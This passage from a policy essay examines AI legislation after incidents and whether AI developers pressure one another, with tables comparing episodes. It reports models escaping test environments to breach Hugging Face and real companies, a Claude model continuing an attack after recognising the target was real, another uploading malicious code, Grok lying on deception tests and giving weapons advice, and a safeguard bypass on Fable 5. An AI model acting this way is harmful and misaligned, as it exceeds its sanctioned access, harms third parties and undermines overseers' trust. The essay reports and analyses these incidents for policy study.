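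The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, which began with the alarm over Mythos and not with the Hugging Face breach.

The SAFE AI Act has a more visible connection to the breach. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had announced an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft that followed would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make a developer liable for what its model does to third parties, even if the developer never intended it. Hugging Face was one such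 third party in the breach. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The treatment of state laws also changed. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Companies had wanted a single national standard, so this was a loss for all of them, including those that had no incidents.

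No one can say precisely how much of this change came from the breach. Between June and December, Congress also saw Anthropic's own incidents, Coxon's resignation and an election that went badly for the industry's candidates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Kahn and Forlini interviewed in July, doubted that the breach on its own would bring regulation but thought it added to the alarm over Mythos. That seems about right, since the breach gave legislators a concrete example when many of them already wanted to act.

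As of 6 December 2026, none of these bills had become law. This counts only slightly against the prediction, because Congress had had less than five months to act. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though President Trump could still veto what they pass.

If binding rules come, they may also fall on companies that had nothing to do with the breach. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that governments were likely to restrict openly available models with advanced hacking abilities. The breach would be an odd justification for that, because the models that escaped belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed. Hugging Face also had to defend itself with an open Chinese model because the American ones kept refusing its requests.

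The table separates the two restrictions of June 2026 because they fell on different companies.

| Incident | At fault | Who faced restrictions | Binding? | How long | Was the incident the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise accident, October 2023 | Cruise, after a human driver's collision | Cruise only | Yes | Cruise never resumed driverless rides | Yes, together with Cruise's misleading account |
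| Grok images, from December 2025 | xAI | Grok, through national blocks; users of any image tool, through general laws | Yes | Blocks: up to about three weeks; laws: no end date | Yes for the blocks; it mostly hastened the laws |
| Fable 5 safeguard bypass, June 2026 | Anthropic, which disputed the danger | Anthropic | Yes | 18 days | Yes, with alarm over Mythos and perhaps an older quarrel |
| GPT-5.6 release, June 2026 | Nobody | OpenAI | Formally no | 13 days | The Fable 5 bypass probably mattered less than Mythos |
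| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI | Six companies, through a voluntary accord | No | Since 29 September 2026 | Partly |

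## Whether AI developers have pressed one another for fear of backlash

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, five other companies signed the same White House accord as OpenAI. A developer that expected something like this had a reason to make its rivals more careful beforehand. Four questions help to show whether any developer has acted on that reason:

- Was the action aimed at a rival?
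- Did it cost the company or person who took it anything?
- Did they give fear of backlash as the reason?
- Did the rival change what it was doing?

Answering yes to all four questions would be strong evidence that fear of backlash leads AI developers to press one another. If only the third answer is no, developers have still pressed one another, but any claim about their motive is a guess.

### Criticism of xAI in July 2025

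The clearest case of public pressure began when xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, a report on how a developer tested a model and what dangers it found. At about the same time, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, by Al-Sibai, reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" encouraged emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, since both had recently released models before publishing the models' cards, but said that they at least tested their models and wrote up the results.

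xAI had less excuse than a newcomer. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the company had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied to the critics that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

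The criticism was aimed at a rival, but the critics gave up little by making it, since they only posted on X. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he works for a competitor, and that "it's not about competition", but a competitor would say that whether or not it was true. Marks is more credible because he later said things that were awkward for his own employer. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Marks was one of two current employees who publicly confirmed parts of Coxon's warning, as Fortune (2026) reported.

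Neither researcher mentioned restrictions on the industry. They objected to the danger to users and to xAI's departure from what other developers did.

xAI did change. Two weeks after the release, an employee advertised for safety engineers, whom he said the company urgently needed. When someone asked whether xAI did safety at all, he answered that it was "working on it", according to The Verge Today. On 20 August, about five weeks after the criticism, the company published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It contained the sort of result the critics had wanted to see. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 answered at least 60 percent of the questions in a virology test on which human experts average 22 percent. xAI said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

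The safety work behind the card was weaker than the card made it look. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, describes a limit that xAI set itself that August, which was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time. The company's next model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied 71.9 percent of the time, and xAI released it anyway, on the grounds that people would use it mainly for programming. The post also reports that Grok 4 would still explain how to make the nerve gas sarin about a week after the card appeared, though it soon stopped.

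xAI has kept up the habit of publishing, with cards for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026. Rival researchers probably deserve some credit for the first card, but they weren't the only ones pressing. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, warns customers in Microsoft's *Grok 4* listing that the model did worse in its safety tests than others it offers. A seller that says this about its own stock gives up some sales, and xAI would have noticed. The law helped to sustain the change. At the very end of December 2025, as California's SB 53 was about to take effect, xAI (2025) published a new safety framework and stated that it complied with that law.

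xAI's omission was also easy to see because the other developers usually published cards. King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care may have similarly drawn attention to the chemical companies that hadn't joined.

### Rivals' silence over Grok's images

If fear of restrictions had motivated the criticism of July 2025, there should have been much more criticism in January 2026. By then, Grok's sexualised images had led three countries to block it and other governments to open investigations, but rivals seem to have said very little.

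The Atlantic asked xAI's main investors about the images, as well as Google and four other companies that supply xAI with chips or other infrastructure. None would comment, according to The Verge Today's *All's quiet on the xAI investor front*. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their app stores, and neither company had replied when Lawfare described the request. Google develops rival models and runs one of the two main app stores, so it could have put far more pressure on xAI than a researcher posting on X could.

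Google also had reasons not to remove Musk's apps. When Britain threatened to act against X, the US State Department said that "nothing is off the table". Removing the apps might have provoked the American government to act against the company responsible, the kind of political backlash that Anthropic later warned its investors about. Google's own safeguards were also imperfect. When Wired tested several chatbots months later, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused requests for degrading images of famous women, while Google's Gemini refused one request but fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

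OpenAI and Google tightened their own safeguards instead of pressing xAI. After a security firm reported a flaw that let users create intimate images with ChatGPT, OpenAI fixed it, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*. A company would do this if it feared being the next to get into trouble, but if it feared being punished for what Grok had done, it would have more reason to press xAI as well.

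xAI blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing on 14 January, after what Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) calls widespread criticism. Governments were already acting by then, so there is little need to look for an influence from competitors. Some researchers at rival companies may have complained without any journalist noticing, but their employers evidently didn't want to lead a campaign.

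### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to peer inspection in early summer 2025, when they tested each other's models. They published the results together in late August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

Anthropic and OpenAI put the models into invented situations to see whether they would help with misuse, flatter users who were wrong, sabotage their work or try to preserve themselves. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best. OpenAI's other three models helped with misuse more readily, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious, but often flattered users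 and occasionally confirmed users' delusions.

Both companies made a real sacrifice by letting a direct competitor test their models with some of the safety filters relaxed and then publish embarrassing findings. INPO's inspectors see much more, though. They spend two weeks inside a plant and return for later inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to finished models, not to internal records or staff, and neither had to fix what the other found. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so it's hard to tell whether Anthropic's findings changed anything.

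Anthropic's researchers explained that they needed to know how often AI systems might take unwanted actions that could cause serious harm. The concern they stated was about the models rather than Congress.

Soon after the joint tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The two companies don't appear to have published a second round. The episode suggests that voluntary peer inspection would be hard for companies that, unlike the utilities behind INPO, compete for customers.

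### What the Frontier Model Forum does

A permanent body could keep such exchanges going during a quarrel, but the Frontier Model Forum requires fairly little of its members. They help fund it and take part in its workshops and other activities. They have also agreed to share some information with one another, but the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

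By Thomas's count, which leaves out Chinese companies, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum in April 2026. The Forum therefore couldn't press xAI as a member, even though researchers at two member companies had called it irresponsible and reckless. INPO could rely on an insurer to make leaving expensive, but xAI seems to lose very little by staying out of the Forum. It can still use the Forum's work, and xAI (2025) lists the Forum's best practices, such as its methods for attacking a model to find weaknesses, among the standards it refers to.

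The Forum's best-known work in 2026 dealt with outsiders copying its members' models. In "adversarial distillation", an outsider sends a model large numbers of prompts and trains a cheaper model on the answers. *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share ways to stop this. OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

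This work mainly protects the members' property, though there is also a safety argument for it, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and a foreign government could use it to develop weapons. It shows that fierce competitors can share sensitive information when each is losing money to the same outsiders. But a company can tell that somebody is copying its model and roughly what that costs, whereas it can't tell how much a rival's improved testing would reduce the chance of a future law.

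### Amazon and the Fable 5 safeguard

Amazon affected another developer more than any critic did. Its researchers found a way past the safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5. Their discovery led to the government's June 2026 directive and the suspension of Anthropic's two best models. Anthropic strengthened the safeguard before Fable 5 returned.

Amazon is an unusual rival because it develops its own models but also owns part of Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers. Amazon therefore lost sales during the suspension, and its customers got Fable 5 back slightly later than Anthropic's own did. Amazon might not have expected the suspension, since a researcher who reports a weakness would normally expect the developer to fix it, not the government to force the model off the market.

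Amazon's motive isn't known. It runs the computers that many other businesses rely on, so it would be an obvious victim of AI-assisted hacking, and its customers might blame it for selling them a dangerous model. Fear of backlash seems less likely, because a company that feared restrictions on the industry would want such a weakness fixed quietly. Officials who learn of it may respond by imposing those restrictions.

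As at Peach Bottom, a company changed its conduct substantially only after the government intervened. Amazon's researchers supplied the finding, but Anthropic acted so fast because of the directive.

### Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an accident at its rival OpenAI led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, although OpenAI hadn't asked it to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records for similar incidents two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It halted all its hacking tests on the first day and had found three incidents by the end of the second.

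In all three incidents, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

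Publishing this had downsides for Anthropic. It had got in touch with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says the incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure. Senator Mark Warner cited Anthropic's admission as a reason to make testing mandatory, and President Trump told reporters on the day of the announcement that "We're looking at controls", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*.

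Anthropic's disclosure of the incidents gave Warner a good argument for new rules. A company that mainly wanted to avoid such rules would hardly have done that, but Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and may not have minded much. It may also have expected the incidents to come out eventually and to look far worse if someone else revealed them.

Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews and commended OpenAI for publishing its report. This is mild peer pressure, but Anthropic also listed the ways in which its own incidents were less alarming. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used a connection that someone had left open, and Anthropic's newest model had stopped on its own. These points are fair, but one would expect a company to make them when comparing itself with its main competitor.

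The appeal probably made little difference to OpenAI, which was already investigating incidents beyond the Hugging Face breach. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had found more cases of models escaping their test environments, and that this wider inquiry gained momentum shortly before Anthropic's announcement. It isn't clear whether Google, Meta or xAI searched their own records.

Anthropic said only that it began the review in response to OpenAI's incident. It later concluded that a test of a powerful model now needs the same security as any other use of it. Liability may also have been a motive, because once OpenAI had shown that a model could get out of a test unnoticed, a developer that didn't check its own records might have looked negligent in court. In September Anthropic published a follow-up in which its newer models behaved better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident but still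 took harmful actions at rates it called concerning.

### The missing joint response

The utilities responded to Three Mile Island by jointly founding INPO within nine months. AI developers do not seem to have set up a joint inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, through the Frontier Model Forum or otherwise.

Some of them did act together that week, but this is easier to explain as lobbying than as pressure on one another. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that openly downloadable models help American developers and cybersecurity defenders, and rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Work on the letter may well have started before the breach, but within three days of OpenAI's admission, four developers had publicly defended a kind of model that governments were thought likely to restrict.

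In a statement in early September, the legislators responsible for three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to immediately establish an agreed framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to work together until safety research had caught up with what their models could do.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that month that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that it was "not alone in this". OpenAI was working on a policy. Without such policies, a developer learns about a rival's accident only if the rival or a victim chooses to disclose it.

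### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees were more willing than companies to act together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research, in case the world needed to. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

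An early copy of the open letter in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. According to a count relayed by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. thezvi adds that xAI was the only large American developer conspicuously missing.

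The statement was addressed to Washington, but some signatories hoped it would also influence other companies. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at each laboratory in the United States and China see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. A few commenters came closer to criticizing their own employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

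Signing required little sacrifice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Still, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories in the early copy, signed anonymously and may have seen some risk in signing. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later, with the support of a third party, rather than a pause now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

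Seventy signatories explained their reasons in public comments. Most wrote about the speed of progress, the race between companies or countries, or the danger of losing control of AI. Three came fairly close to expressing fear of a backlash. Dawn Song of Meta warned that a way of pacing AI "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Danny Sawyer of Google preferred a planned effort to one suddenly imposed by governments in reaction to a crisis, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought a crisis was a sure way to get a bad mechanism.

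These three expected a disaster to produce bad rules, much as Anthropic had in October 2024. They worried that the rules would do more harm than good or concentrate power. None of the seventy mentioned blameless companies losing business, but people rarely give commercial reasons in a public appeal, so some may still have had them. Most of the signatories were employees, who have less to lose from a licensing delay than their companies do.

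By early December, the statement hadn't led to an agreement to slow down. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both cited competition law as one obstacle.

OpenAI had made a more demanding promise long before. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI said that a race might leave no time for safety precautions. It has not publicly acted on the promise and may never have to, because it can decide for itself which projects are close enough and careful enough.

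### Joint secrecy, and dismissals at OpenAI

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and each brought forward its own move to newer encryption standards.

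Either company could have won a great deal of scientific prestige by publishing first, so the two competitors each gave up something valuable and apparently trusted the other to do the same. Neither was trying to make the other's models safer. They said they were concerned about the security of the internet, and that there was no immediate threat to the public. Fear of backlash could have played a part, since publication might have caused panic and brought severe restrictions on both. But that fear isn't needed to explain their decision, because releasing a method for breaking encryption would have been reckless even if no government ever responded.

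Two months earlier, OpenAI had shown how wary a developer can be of information getting out. On 9 October it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak said that the job included talking to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but that the company objected to how Korbak had done so. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

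Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can value outside evaluation and still dismiss someone for mishandling secrets. But the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which would weaken peer pressure even if the dismissals were justified. Developers can't inspect one another, so an evaluator that works with several of them, such as METR, is the closest they have to an INPO inspector. Anthropic had also approached METR to review its July incidents. If employees are afraid to talk frankly to METR, problems at one company are less likely to reach anybody who could press for a remedy.

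OpenAI's lobbying is also contrary evidence. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed out in September that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Those audits would also have covered its rivals, so a developer worried about a rival's accident should have seen some benefit in them.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

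The table sets out the answers to the four questions. The second column includes actions that only partly concerned a rival.

| Episode | Aimed at a rival? | Costly? | Backlash given as the reason? | Did the rival change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of xAI, July 2025 | Yes | Slightly | No | Yes, on paper; other pressures contributed |
| Mutual testing, summer 2025 | Yes, by agreement | Yes | No | Unknown |
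| Grok's images, January 2026 | No known action | – | – | Yes, under pressure from governments |
| Sharing information on copying, 2026 | No | Slightly | No | – |
| Amazon's finding on Fable 5, June 2026 | Partly | Yes | Not known | Yes, under a government order |
| Anthropic's review, July 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | OpenAI was already reviewing its records |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Partly | Slightly | Three of 70 comments came close | No agreement by December |
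| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | No | Yes | No | Both companies withheld their methods |

None of the episodes meets all four criteria. In most of them, another motive explains what happened at least as well as fear of backlash does.

Concern about the harm itself best explains why AI developers have pressed one another. Barak, Marks and nearly all the signatories gave it as their reason, and several of them said things inconvenient for their employers. That concern doesn't explain the silence over Grok's images, which hurt a great many people. Rivalry and politics explain the silence better, since Google had business with xAI and could expect trouble from Washington if it acted.

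Rivalry can also produce useful criticism. A developer gains when customers believe a competitor is careless, so it has a reason to expose bad practice even if no new law is likely. But rivalry rewards a company for looking safer than its competitors rather than for making them safe. It also doesn't easily explain the mutual tests or the cryptography statement, in which both companies gave something up.

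Customers and recruits probably had some influence on xAI. Microsoft's warning reached businesses that might have bought Grok 4, and a company that safety researchers elsewhere call reckless will find it harder to hire them. Dario Amodei relies on the same competition for staff when he has new recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Concern about liability fits Anthropic's review best, though a company worried only about lawsuits might have told the victims privately and published nothing.

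The best evidence that fear of restrictions motivates developers came after the controls on Fable 5 ended, when Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a way around a model's safeguards is. One of the four had just lost 18 days of sales, and all of them would benefit if officials reacted more predictably next time. The work may also make models safer. But the companies were mostly trying to agree on how to rate weaknesses, and none was pressing a careless rival to fix one.

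The timing also counts against fear of backlash as a general motive. Developers criticized xAI over a missing document that interested few politicians, but kept quiet when governments on several continents threatened to act over its images. Fear of backlash should have led them to press xAI hardest over the images, when governments were angriest.

Evidence of private pressure could change this picture, but companies have good reasons not to disclose it. The public knows about INPO's three years of warnings to the Philadelphia Electric Company because the company's president passed Zack Pate's letter on to the NRC. AI developers may have sent one another similar letters, but a company that received one would have had no such regulator to forward it to.
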